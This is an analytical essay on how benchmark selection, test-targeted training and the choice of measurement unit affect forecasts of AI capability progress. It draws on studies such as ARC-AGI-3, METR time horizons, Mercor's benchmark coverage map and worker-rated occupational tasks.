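Some designers instead choose tasks that AI systems do badly. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, makes the ARC-AGI series out of puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI systems. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small interactive games without instructions, so a player has to work out the goal and the rules. People with no prior knowledge of the games solved all of them, while every leading AI model tested at launch scored below 1%, according to The Decoder.

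The next models did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. In many games, the models correctly identified what a single action did but not how the whole game worked. Yet GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Either result alone would give a badly mistaken idea of the system's general level.

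The official scores may understate what AI can do. They depend on both whether a system finishes the game and how efficiently it acts compared with people, and the main results are for models without special software around them. In July 2026, a system called Tycho scored 100% on the public demonstration games at a cost of $2,986, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Tycho wraps a model in software that keeps one continuous conversation per game and can build a working model of the rules, test it against what has happened, and use it to plan. Its builders could study the demonstration games in advance, so the result isn't comparable with scores on hidden games, but it suggests that much of the failure came from how people were using the models.

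Cost limits also hide some ability. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. That limit is sensible for a test of efficient learning, but someone forecasting a dangerous capability would also want to know what an attacker with a larger budget could achieve.

AI scores poorly at first on a test chosen for its weaknesses, but its scores can still rise quickly. According to the blogger ddxgz, ARC-AGI-2 was almost saturated when its successor came out, about a year after ARC-AGI-2's release. Because each version replaces one that AI has nearly mastered, the newest always makes AI look weak, and the speed of progress is visible only across the series. This kind of selection is the more serious risk for forecasters of dangerous capabilities, because it could lead them to expect a threat too late.

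### What rankings still tell us

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports his view that they are fundamentally broken but fixable, and that they have driven progress despite their flaws. The article gives two examples. In 1987, a US defence agency's first test of automatic speech transcription showed that the most advanced AI could do no better than simple statistical methods. In 2012, a neural network easily beat every other program at labelling the images in ImageNet, which set off the current era of AI.

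In both cases, researchers learned something important from how the methods compared, and the exact scores hardly mattered. This is partly why flawed tests can still be useful. An unrepresentative set of questions may raise or lower every system's score while leaving the better system ahead. Rankings become unreliable when selection affects systems differently, as when designers filter questions against particular models or a developer enters 27 variants and a rival enters one. They are also less informative when the leading systems' scores are too close to separate.

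As Lewis argued, however, a ranking doesn't measure how large the gains are, so a forecaster needs more than a ranking. Rankings can also influence later progress. The 1987 result helped cause a long decline in funding and interest, according to Quanta, and the 2012 result drew researchers toward neural networks.

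## Whether being tracked makes a capability improve faster

A published benchmark gives developers a target, so tracking a capability may itself speed up progress on it. But developers can train on any task that a computer can score, whether or not anyone publishes a benchmark for it. Either effect would make tracked domains improve faster than untracked ones. Trend data alone can't show which is responsible, though training experiments provide somewhat better evidence.

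### Why easy checking speeds up progress

In reinforcement learning, a developer has a system attempt a task several times, scores each attempt, and adjusts the system to make the better attempts more likely. This takes many scored attempts. One training run in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) used about 14,000. A computer can score that many programs by running tests on them, but scoring 14,000 business plans would take a large staff of judges.

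The system also has to succeed sometimes. Suppose it attempts a task eight times, solves it with probability q each time, and gets credit only for complete success. If all eight attempts succeed or all fail, there is nothing to learn from comparing them. The chance of this is

q⁸ + (1 − q)⁸,

which is under 1% when q is 0.5, 43% when q is 0.1 and 92% when q is 0.01. Training therefore works best on tasks that a system has begun to solve, and benchmark designers favour those tasks too. Mehta and colleagues get more out of hard tasks by giving partial credit for each requirement met, but this too needs a program that can check each requirement.

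Checks that are easy to run also help a system after training, because it can write a program, test it, fix what fails and try again. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* notes that precisely specified tasks are especially well suited to this, and that AI seems able to do some software tasks that might take people weeks.

None of this requires a public benchmark, because a developer can write or buy its own checks. Easy checking therefore makes a capability both more likely to be tracked and faster to improve. The targeting effect speeds progress further, for example when a developer chooses training data that raises the score on a well-known test, or assigns more staff to a domain because rivals publish results in it.

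Researchers could isolate the targeting effect by publishing a random half of a set of tests and keeping the rest private. They could isolate the effect of easy checking by keeping all the tests private and comparing domains that are easy to check with ones that are not.

Developers aim at benchmarks. In the LessWrong discussion *Are the AI labs just cheating?*, a commenter speaking for Google DeepMind says the company tries to keep test questions out of its training data but does "hill climb on notable benchmarks", meaning it makes changes that raise the scores. The commenter thinks some overfitting is likely.

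### Benchmarks and gaps

The AI Futures Project's 2025 forecast, *AI 2027*, relied partly on a method called "benchmarks and gaps". A forecaster estimates when AI will saturate a benchmark of AI research engineering, then adds time for crossing the gaps between that benchmark and the real job. The gaps include longer projects, larger codebases and weaker feedback.

A critic of the method argued in 2025 that AI should cross the gaps more slowly than it climbs the benchmarks, for the following reasons:

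1. Developers work to raise benchmark scores, which improves performance on benchmark tasks more than on similar tasks without benchmarks.
2. Tasks that are easy to benchmark resemble one another in other ways. Gains therefore spread among them, as from one academic exam to another, without necessarily reaching work that is hard to measure.
3. Developers improve a system more slowly when they can't tell whether a change has helped.

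If this is right, a forecaster who assumes that AI will cross the gaps as fast as it has recently improved on benchmarks will predict too early a date for the milestone.

The reasons are plausible, but the critic's evidence came from using AI systems. The critic expected to lose a programming contest to the best models of the time, yet thought that Claude 3.7 Sonnet couldn't do the critic's job unaided for even an hour. This suggests that AI was better at benchmarks than at work in early 2025, not that it was improving faster at them. Another example does concern the rate of improvement. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, AI went from little better than guessing to better than experts in 18 months, while the critic thought that AI's usefulness as a research assistant had grown much less. But that is one user's impression, and nobody had measured usefulness on a scale that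 would allow a comparison.

The argument is also hard to test, because a gap that someone learns to measure becomes a benchmark. The remaining gaps are unmeasured by definition, so no measurement could show that they were closing quickly. To solve this, researchers could list gaps, build tests for them later, and run both old and new systems on those tests. This would give them a rate of progress for a period when no benchmark existed, as long as the old systems were still available.

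### Where progress sped up

If easy checking or targeting matters, progress should have sped up most in domains that suit reinforcement learning, which developers began to use much more heavily in 2024. In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for this speed-up in its own index, METR's time horizons, a combined mathematics index and an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which systems write code for unusual machine learning problems. It fitted eight curves to the early part of each record, checked how well each curve predicted the following months, then added the next observation and repeated the test.

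Progress sped up on the first three measures. Two straight lines fitted the data best, one for older models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single line fitted best, with no sign of a speed-up.

The three-to-one split in these results is weaker evidence than it seems. Epoch's general index includes several of the tests in its mathematics index, so the measures overlap. Reasoning models also differed from older ones in several ways, including how much computing power they used to answer a question, so reinforcement learning may explain only part of the change.

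A computer scores WeirdML too, so progress on it should have sped up if easy checking were enough, but no speed-up was detected. Leading developers had not reported WeirdML scores when Ho and colleagues checked, and Epoch suggests that recent training had not focused on its unusual setup. The result therefore fits the view that progress speeds up on the kinds of task that developers train on. But a system taking WeirdML gets only five attempts and no outside tools, so it can't benefit much from repeated checking. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably.

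None of the four measures covers work that is hard to check. Epoch warns that progress on such work may not have sped up as much, but its data can't show whether that is true.

### Practising for the test

An experiment on older models gives much more direct evidence of targeting. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 56 language models, some trained before November 2023 and some after. Around that time, developers began to describe practices such as adding question-and-answer material to training data and choosing data by its effect on benchmark scores. These practices prepare a model for the kind of task in the test, but they are not cheating because the model never sees the test questions.

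The researchers fitted the formula

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r,

where C is the computing power used in training, c is the level (on the log scale) at which a model starts to beat guessing, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computing power. The lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

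The researchers then gave every model the same additional training on similar tasks, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions or 600,000 mathematics problems. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on each test, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers gave this training to only some of the older models, those models led the rest by 9 and 22 points, close to the gaps the researchers had set out to explain.

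The newer models' gains are still real, because a model that has practised school mathematics is better at it. Developers may have added such material because users wanted help with mathematics, not because GSM8K existed, so the main result can't fully separate targeting from other reasons to train on a task.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also tested models on ARC and HellaSwag, which normally score a model by which of several answers it assigns the highest probability. Newer models had no significant lead under that scoring. When the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, the newer models led by about as much as they did on MMLU. The questions were the same and equally easy to check in both versions, but the second version resembled MMLU, one of the most influential benchmarks of the time. This is good evidence that targeting affects scores even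 when ease of checking stays the same.

This effect probably can't sustain a trend for long, however. The extra practice helped older models greatly but newer ones much less, which suggests that developers of the newer models had already got most of the gain from such practice. A trend fitted to the years when developers adopted these practices would be too steep, but one fitted to later years might not be, unless new benchmarks kept introducing new formats to practise.

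### Comparing reported and unreported benchmarks

Ho and colleagues looked for targeting across many benchmarks at once. They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight leading developers had ever reported a score on it. Because the unreported benchmarks tended to be newer and harder, they used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, nine reported and ten unreported. They found that systems were only 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, or about two months of progress.

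They fitted their formula separately to each group and compared the resulting capability estimates. Separate fits have different zero points and units, so one benchmark has to appear in both groups to put the estimates on the same scale. Because the choice of shared benchmark could affect the answer, they tried every benchmark as the shared one and averaged the results.

To test whether chance could explain the difference, they repeatedly split the benchmarks into two random groups. The random splits produced a gap at least as large as the observed one 10% to 37% of the time, depending on the shared benchmark. This is weak evidence that the effect of targeting is small. If the random gaps follow a bell curve, these percentages imply a standard error of roughly 0.1 units or more, so a true gap of 0.3 units, or about half a year's progress, would also fit the data.

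The test can detect only an advantage that is larger for some systems than for others, because an expected score depends on C − D, capability minus difficulty. If practice makes every system perform 0.3 units better on the reported benchmarks, lowering those benchmarks' difficulties by 0.3 units fits the scores equally well, with no change in the systems' capabilities. The shared benchmark doesn't prevent this, because the difficulties of all the others can still change. Comparing how fast capability rises in the two fits would be more informative, since an advantage that grew with each generation of systems should make the rise steeper on the reported benchmarks.

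Even with a better formula, comparing the two groups would not reveal a bias they share. The unreported benchmarks include playing a factory-building computer game and producing computer-aided designs. Like the reported ones, nearly all are self-contained tasks that a program can score. If training on checkable tasks had put AI two years further ahead on both groups than on, say, managing people, the difference between the groups would be unchanged. Ho and colleagues could see that Claude models were unusually good at code because they had other developers' models to compare them with. If every developer had emphasised code equally, their fit would have shown nothing unusual.

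### How far the gains spread

Mehta and colleagues show how training can raise scores on benchmarks that a developer never targeted. They trained an open Chinese model, Kimi K2.7 Code, on 1,700 programming tasks written by experts. The three researchers work for Surge AI, which produced the tasks and so has an interest in showing that the tasks are effective. They tested the model on six outside benchmarks, four of which came out after Surge had collected its tasks. The table omits one benchmark, a revision of Terminal-Bench 3.

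| Benchmark | Newer than the training tasks? | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | No | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | No | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| DeepSWE | Yes | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | Yes | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| SWE-Marathon | Yes | 5.0% | 25.0% |

Some of these results rest on few tasks (on SWE-Marathon, the number solved rose from one to five out of twenty), but the gains on the three newer benchmarks together are very unlikely to be due to chance. Nobody could have chosen the training tasks to suit those benchmarks. A comparison of targeted and untargeted benchmarks would miss this kind of gain, because scores would rise in both groups.

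The researchers also compared the model's attempts before and after training. The original model had usually come close. Its typical failed attempt on DeepSWE passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. On tasks it newly solved, the trained model followed the whole specification and checked its own work more thoroughly. Mehta and colleagues conclude that it had learned how to finish work rather than new facts about programming. This habit might also help with work that is hard to check, but all six benchmarks test work a program can score.

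In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether gains spread to open-ended conversation. They trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts each. Some copies learned from a verifier, which checks the final answer, and others from a reward model, a second AI system that is trained on human preferences and scores the whole response. The last two columns of the next table show how often a judge preferred the model's replies to a reference system's.

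| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, with verifier | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, with reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Conversation, with reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on checkable mathematics gave 45% of the improvement that conversation training gave on one conversation test and 71% on the other. More checkable data would probably not have closed the gap. Other researchers had used a verifier to train an earlier model on 46 times as many questions, from many subjects, and it scored about the same as the mathematics-trained model on both tests. The gains were uneven, as the critic of benchmarks and gaps had said, but much of the improvement still carried over from mathematics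 to conversation.

The bottom row is harder to reconcile with the critic's argument. Conversation has no answer key, yet the model improved greatly at it, and the same training raised its mathematics and code scores almost as much as the verifier did. The verifier had a small advantage on the hardest competition problems and a slightly larger one on a second code test. A domain without automatic checks can therefore improve quickly if a substitute for the checker can be trained on people's preferences.

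Yin and colleagues measured the effect of a fixed amount of training on small models, so their percentages don't measure relative rates of progress across the industry. Another AI system judged the conversations, and it might have favored the same kinds of answers as the reward model. The conversation-trained model still led on Arena-Hard after a correction for length and formatting, which are the most obvious ways to get a higher score from such a judge.

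Conversation is also an easy case because people can tell fairly quickly which of two replies they prefer. When a task's results take months to appear, as in running a laboratory or a company, a reward model can only score how good a plan looks. The argument that gaps close slowly is strongest for these tasks, which neither study tested.

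## Progress on broader samples of AI tasks

If researchers mostly track domains where AI improves quickly, AI should improve more slowly on a broad sample of work than on the usual benchmarks. By late 2026, several groups had data that could test this. One group used the same test for computing work and other text-based work, and found that AI improved at a broadly similar pace on both. The pace may differ more between well-defined and open-ended tasks, but how much it differs, and even which kind improves faster, depends on the unit used to measure progress.

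### How much work benchmarks cover

The US Department of Labor's O*NET database divides the workforce into 923 occupations and lists 18,797 tasks that people in them do. Lawyers, for example, draft wills and leases. In *A benchmark map of the US economy*, Mercor, a company that sells AI evaluations, used a language model to match every prompt in 29 benchmarks to these tasks. It counted a task as covered if at least five prompts matched it. Only 924 tasks (5%) were covered, spread over 208 occupations. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

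Coverage varies widely between fields. The benchmarks cover 29 of the 36 computing and mathematical occupations and 33 of the 48 in business and finance, but only 12 of the 89 for healthcare practitioners and 9 of the 62 in education. Six of the 22 job families have no covered occupations. Tasks are more likely to be covered if their occupation has a large total payroll, or if earlier research classed the task as exposed to AI. For example, the benchmarks cover many of the AI-exposed tasks that lawyers do, but hardly any of those that legal secretaries do.

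Mercor profits from gaps in coverage. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, its chief executive, Foody (2026), announced $750 million in new funding, at a $20 billion valuation, to expand its evaluation and training business. The 29 benchmarks include Mercor's own. The company acknowledges that any incomplete list understates coverage and that it can't say by how much. It also left out saturated benchmarks and those made up only of questions, and it capped the number per job family because software and research dominate popular benchmarks. A fuller list would therefore show more coverage, perhaps mostly in software.

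However, five prompts don't make a record of progress, and Mercor didn't count how many of these tasks have scores from several dates.

Even a rough coverage figure is useful, because the bias from a skewed selection depends on coverage. At 5% coverage, the square-root term in Meng's identity is 4.4. If the correlation between whether a task is covered and AI's rate of progress on it were 0.25, the average rate across covered tasks would be 1.1 standard deviations above the average across all tasks. Mercor's map doesn't include that correlation, because it records where benchmarks exist but not how fast AI improves there.

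### Trends outside software

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* examined rates of progress beyond METR's own software tasks, using public scores on nine existing benchmarks to estimate time horizons in other fields.

| Domain | 50% time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
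| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured by another method | About 20 months |

In computer use, AI was about two years behind its performance in software and mathematics, but its time horizon was doubling about as fast. Inaccurate mouse clicks may explain part of the lag, since they caused 75% of failures on one computer-use benchmark, according to its creators.

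Driving improved far more slowly. Over three years, a horizon that doubles every four months grows 512-fold, while one that doubles every 20 months grows about 3.5-fold. Driving was also the only domain in which METR used records of real-world performance rather than benchmark scores. This fits the pattern we would expect if benchmarks favour fast-improving domains, but it is a single case. Unlike the other domains, driving is also physical, and the data cover only one company's product.

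METR suggested that the other domains might be skewed because benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train on. Benchmark builders may also choose domains in which they expect progress soon after publication. METR had few domains with short horizons, so it couldn't tell whether AI tends to catch up in them or get stuck. It noted that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, mostly require skills that the benchmarks don't test. So the study shows that software isn't exceptional among benchmarked domains, but it provides little evidence about domains without benchmarks.

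METR also filtered benchmarks by whether difficulty rose with task length, because a time horizon makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. It dropped a benchmark if, for more than half of the AI systems, doubling a task's length cut the log-odds of success by less than 0.25. Tests of video understanding failed this requirement. Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy, for instance, fell only from 82% on videos under two minutes to 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Leaving such tests out was reasonable, but METR's comparison therefore covers only domains where longer tasks are harder for AI.

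For some benchmarks, METR had only overall scores, so it assumed that each doubling of task length cut the log-odds of success by 0.6, the average on its own tasks. It compared the results of this assumption with more detailed data for a mathematics contest, a science test and a programming test. The assumption made progress look faster on all three, though missing scores for early systems probably explain the difference on the mathematics contest.

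### Thousands of tasks rated by workers

A much broader sample comes from Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They started from the O*NET list, as Mercor did, but measured how well AI did the tasks:

1. GPT-4 screened 18,786 tasks and kept the 11,768 (63%) on which it judged that a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time.
2. GPT-5 wrote realistic examples of each task, about 150 words long and containing all the information needed to do it. It also checked that a text response would be enough.
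3. Five of 41 language models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, answered each example in at most 700 words.
4. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A rating of 7 or more meant that a manager could use the answer without edits.

The results cover 6,648 tasks and more than 60,000 ratings. The closest earlier study, OpenAI's GDPval, compared AI and human work in 44 occupations.

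Across all models, 60% of answers were usable without edits. The success rate of each period's best models on tasks that take a person 90 minutes rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The time horizon doubled every 2.7 months, compared with about four months on METR's software tasks over roughly the same period. Taken at face value, this contradicts the idea that researchers track domains where AI improves unusually fast.

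The sample covers many occupations, but every task had to fit into a single written prompt, so none required opening a file, using software or dealing with a colleague. Mertens and colleagues therefore make no claim about work in general.

Screening by GPT-4 also excluded 37% of the tasks, including those that are mainly physical. Keeping only tasks on which a language model looked useful almost certainly raised the average success rate. The effect on the measured rate of progress is less clear. The sample exaggerates progress if AI has stalled on the excluded tasks, but AI could also be improving quickly on some of them from a low starting point.

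Each participant picked a task from a list for their occupation, so the 6,648 tasks were also not a random sample of those that passed the screen. The early results probably lean toward tasks that people found familiar or appealing. The survey is meant to cover the remaining tasks eventually, which would remove this problem.

### A faster horizon and a slower gain

A time horizon doubles when AI has improved enough to offset the extra difficulty of a task twice as long. If long tasks are hardly harder than short ones, a tiny improvement is enough. Mertens and colleagues warn that an almost flat curve could produce an extremely short doubling time with virtually no additional automation. To compare their result with METR's, a forecaster has to take the slope into account:

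log-odds gained per year = doublings per year × log-odds lost per doubling of task length.

In the workers' ratings, making a task ten times as long lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27. On a log scale, a doubling is about 0.3 (log₁₀ 2) of a tenfold increase, so each doubling lowered the log-odds by about 0.08, compared with an average of about 0.6 for METR. Neither group calculated the bottom row of this table, but it follows from their published figures.

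| | Workers' ratings | METR's software tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of the horizon | 2.7 months | 4 months |
| Doublings per year | 4.4 | 3 |
| Log-odds lost per doubling of length | 0.08 | 0.6 |
| Log-odds gained per year | 0.36 | 1.8 |

Progress on the broad sample is about one and a half times as fast when measured in horizons but one-fifth as fast in log-odds. If AI completes a task half the time this year, a gain of 0.36 in log-odds would raise that to 59% next year, whereas a gain of 1.8 would raise it to 86%. The 0.36 figure is consistent with the raw success rates, which rose from 60% to 70% over five quarters, a gain of about 0.35 a year.

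The fivefold gap is a rough estimate. Mertens and colleagues re-estimated the slope from the data behind METR's original study and got 1.08 per tenfold increase, or 0.33 per doubling. That would lower METR's yearly gain to about 1 and the gap to a factor of 2.7. Their estimate may be lower because fitting one curve to AI systems of very different ability tends to flatten it, whereas METR fits a separate curve to each system.

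The broad sample's log-odds gain may also look too small because its tasks vary in difficulty, and averaging over such tasks shrinks the measured gain. For example, suppose AI succeeds 90% of the time on half of the tasks and 10% of the time on the rest, for an average of 50%. If every task then improves by one log-odds, the success rates rise to 96% and 23%, and the average rises to 60%. The log-odds of the average have risen by only 0.4. METR's tasks also vary in difficulty for reasons other than length, but a sample from hundreds of occupations probably varies more.

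Unreliable ratings have a similar effect. If workers misjudged 20% of the answers at random, differences in log-odds around a 50% success rate would shrink by 40%. A 20% error rate is plausible when workers have to judge what a hypothetical manager would accept. But for rating errors alone to explain a fivefold gap, workers would have to misjudge 40% of the answers, which is close to guessing.

Both effects shrink the slope and the yearly gain by about the same proportion, so the doubling time comes out roughly right. Errors in the reported task lengths instead flatten the slope without much changing the yearly gain, which makes the horizon appear to double too quickly. Mertens and colleagues calculate that to turn METR's slope into theirs, workers' time estimates would typically have to be off by a factor of 5.5, which they consider implausible.

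The task format could also flatten the slope. A 150-word prompt and a 700-word answer may leave out much of what makes a 20-hour task hard for a person, such as finding the relevant information or noticing an early mistake. Mertens and colleagues point out that the word limit could instead have steepened the slope by lowering scores on long tasks that need longer answers. Most answers were well under the limit, so the limit probably had little effect.

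### Which unit a forecaster should use

A time horizon is hard to interpret when task length is so weakly related to difficulty. The curve fitted to all the workers' ratings gives a 50% horizon of about 100 hours and an 80% horizon of under three seconds. With METR's slope, the two horizons would differ only about fivefold. The slope on the broad sample is also well below the minimum of 0.25 per doubling that METR required in its study of other domains, so METR would have judged a time horizon meaningless for this sample.

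Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates. They project that by 2030, AI will do most of the tasks in their data to a minimally sufficient standard 88% to 97% of the time. They call this an upper bound because it assumes that the recent pace continues, and they expect limits on computing power to slow progress. But the bound isn't strict, because developers could find new ways to speed up progress.

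Even within their study, the choice of unit determines whether AI appears to be improving faster or more slowly on high-quality work. For work that raters judged better than an average worker's, the horizon doubled every 1.6 months, compared with every 2.7 months for minimally sufficient work. But the failure rate took longer to halve for the better work, at 3.2 to 4.5 years compared with 2.2 to 2.8 years.

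The success rate is the more useful measure for a forecaster who wants to know when AI will do a particular job reliably. By that measure, AI is improving more slowly on the broad sample than on METR's tasks, as the selection hypothesis predicts, though the difference is probably less than a factor of five. Neither study is enough to forecast the length of projects that AI could carry out on its own, because Mertens and colleagues didn't test extended projects and METR's tasks come almost entirely from software and research.

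### The field and the kind of task

Comparing two studies mixes differences between fields with differences in method. Mertens and colleagues also reported results for each job family, using the same procedure for all of them.

| Job family | Success rate | Change in log-odds per tenfold length |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | −0.29 |
| Business and financial operations | 55.6% | −0.18 |
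| Management | 56.0% | −0.28 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 64.9% | −0.06 |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 0.06 |
| Legal | 49.8% | 0.07 |

Computing, the field with the most benchmark coverage on Mercor's map, had a success rate below the 60% average. AI did better on mechanics' work in this table only because the study tested the written parts of that work and not the repairs. More importantly for forecasts, newer models improved by broadly similar amounts across job families, with a few exceptions. This is the best available evidence on whether AI improves faster in software than in other fields, and it shows no large difference.

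The slope for computing was also nearly the same as for the whole sample, and far flatter than METR's, so the choice of field can't explain most of the difference between the two studies. Mertens and colleagues think METR's tasks may be more deterministic, for example finding a particular bug or implementing a known algorithm. The models in METR's tests could also run programs and correct their mistakes, whereas those in the workers' survey just wrote an answer. So the survey would miss much of the progress developers have made by training AI to use software tools.

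A study of accounting points to the same conclusion. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, Barton (2026), a researcher at Mercor, reports hiring 12 junior accountants to do four simplified tasks from the company's accounting benchmark. They averaged 37%, and most attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. Eighteen months earlier, the best models had scored below the accountants' average.

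If the true success rate is now 95%, the gain over those 18 months was at least 2.3 log-odds a year, faster than on METR's software tasks. The accounting tasks were well defined and had clear standards of accuracy. Barton limits the claim to tasks of that kind, and notes that rising benchmark scores have had little visible effect on US productivity. The results show that AI can improve very quickly outside software, but four tasks from a company that sells such tests can't establish a rate for the whole profession.

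Together, these results suggest that forecasters should worry more about oversampling well-specified tasks than about oversampling software tasks. However, AI had improved about as fast on METR's messier original tasks as on the tidy ones, although a program could score nearly all the tasks in the suite. The workers' ratings cover tasks without a fixed answer, but they come from a different test, with different noise and no tools. Nobody has yet given the same AI systems well-specified and open-ended versions of the same jobs, with the same tools, and tracked progress on both for several years.

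### AI on companies' own work

METR's graph of software horizons strongly influences public debate. A Google DeepMind engineer quoted in Transformer considers it many people's introduction to the case for taking AI seriously. Critics of METR's choice of tasks recently gained a new kind of evidence when AI companies began to publish results from their employees' real work.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how much the company's coding agents help its researchers. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but only about 25% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). These success rates differ by 2.4 log-odds, which is more than a year's progress on METR's tasks. Gaps in AI performance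 within one company's software work can therefore be as large as the gaps between fields that forecasters worry about.

Naam used such figures to argue that METR's graph badly overstates what AI can do. Naam converted AI systems' scores on Epoch's index into METR-style horizons and compared them with the same systems' horizons on the companies' internal work. At an 80% success rate, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon, which had a central estimate of about 12 minutes, and 41 times as long as Google's.

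A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at four months per doubling, AI on internal work would be 20 months behind its performance on METR's tasks. If the gap stayed constant, forecasts based on METR's graph would be less than two years too early. Naam also makes the more serious claim that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolated. Four months is a short record, though, and a change in the tasks employees gave agents could alter the trend even if the agents didn't change. People tend to hand over harder work as AI gets better, which would hide some of the progress.

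The 80% threshold also makes the gap look larger if some internal tasks are impossible, an objection that Naam discusses. Suppose no one could do 15% of the tasks, perhaps because an idea doesn't work. An agent would then need to succeed on 94% of the possible tasks to reach 80% overall. On METR's slope, this alone would make the horizon about five times shorter.

The gap is probably smaller at a 50% success rate. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks that take two to four hours, so their 50% horizon was probably around two hours, or ten times their 80% horizon. On METR's slope, the 50% horizon is about five times the 80% horizon, so the 33-fold gap would shrink by about half.

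OpenAI's data are in one way more relevant than a benchmark to forecasts of automated AI research, because they come from actual AI research. But outsiders can't inspect the tasks or rerun old models on them. Companies also choose which figures to release, and Naam criticises Anthropic for publishing less than OpenAI. If an outside evaluator repeatedly tested models on a fixed set of a company's internal tasks, the results would combine the realism of the company data with the consistency of METR's graph.

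METR's measurements are weaker for long tasks. Cotra, who works at METR, writes that the human times for these tasks are more often estimates than measurements. ErnestScribbler adds that METR may have assigned harder tasks to stronger professionals. The times for harder tasks would then be too short compared with those for easier tasks, and AI's time horizon would be growing faster than the graph shows. Testing this would require METR to release more data. Selection within the task suite could therefore make progress look too slow, even if the choice of domain makes it look too fast.

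### Work that needs human judgment

In November 2026, METR responded to criticism of its tasks by adding longer and more open-ended ones. Kinniment and colleagues found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America.

AI did worse on tasks that called for judgment. In one, AI systems designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, AI systems graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

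However, AI is also improving at this kind of work. METR rated the evaluations designed by newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier the best had been "clearly below the bar". Forecasters can't derive a rate from these labels to compare with a doubling time. The gain could be huge or modest, depending on how far below the bar the earlier models were. It is also unclear how METR's bar relates to usefulness, since the staff found none of the designs useful.

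Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. Researchers need expert judges, who are expensive and may change their standards over time. They could reduce this drift by having the same judges score old and new models together without knowing which is which. They would also need enough tasks to separate real progress from luck, which is hard when a single task can take an expert several days.

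These tasks matter more to some forecasts than their share of working hours suggests. METR pointed out in 2025 that the date when AI automates its own research will probably depend on its progress in the skills it masters last. If those skills include choosing research directions and recognising a good evaluation, a forecast for automated AI research depends heavily on tasks for which nobody yet has a reliable trend. Fast average progress on other tasks would not make up for slow progress on these.

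## Which questions AI forecasters ask

Work that needs expert judgment is hard to turn into a trend or a forecasting question. Before anyone can score a forecast, someone has to specify which outcome counts, who will check it and by what date. "Will an AI system score above 90% on this test by December?" meets those conditions, but a question writer who wants a usable answer will probably drop "Will AI be good at managing people by December?" because it doesn't. Forecasters therefore build their track records mostly on capabilities that someone had already found a way to measure.

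### What it takes to settle a question

A benchmark gives the question writer a scoring rule, past scores for forecasters to start from, and usually a public leaderboard. Without a benchmark, the writer needs another rule, such as relying on a named judge. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its 2022 tournament, which it reviews in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Participants had to estimate the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI is, roughly, AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people. Domain experts gave a 9% chance that Bostrom would affirm this, and superforecasters, who have outstanding records in earlier tournaments, gave a 1% chance.

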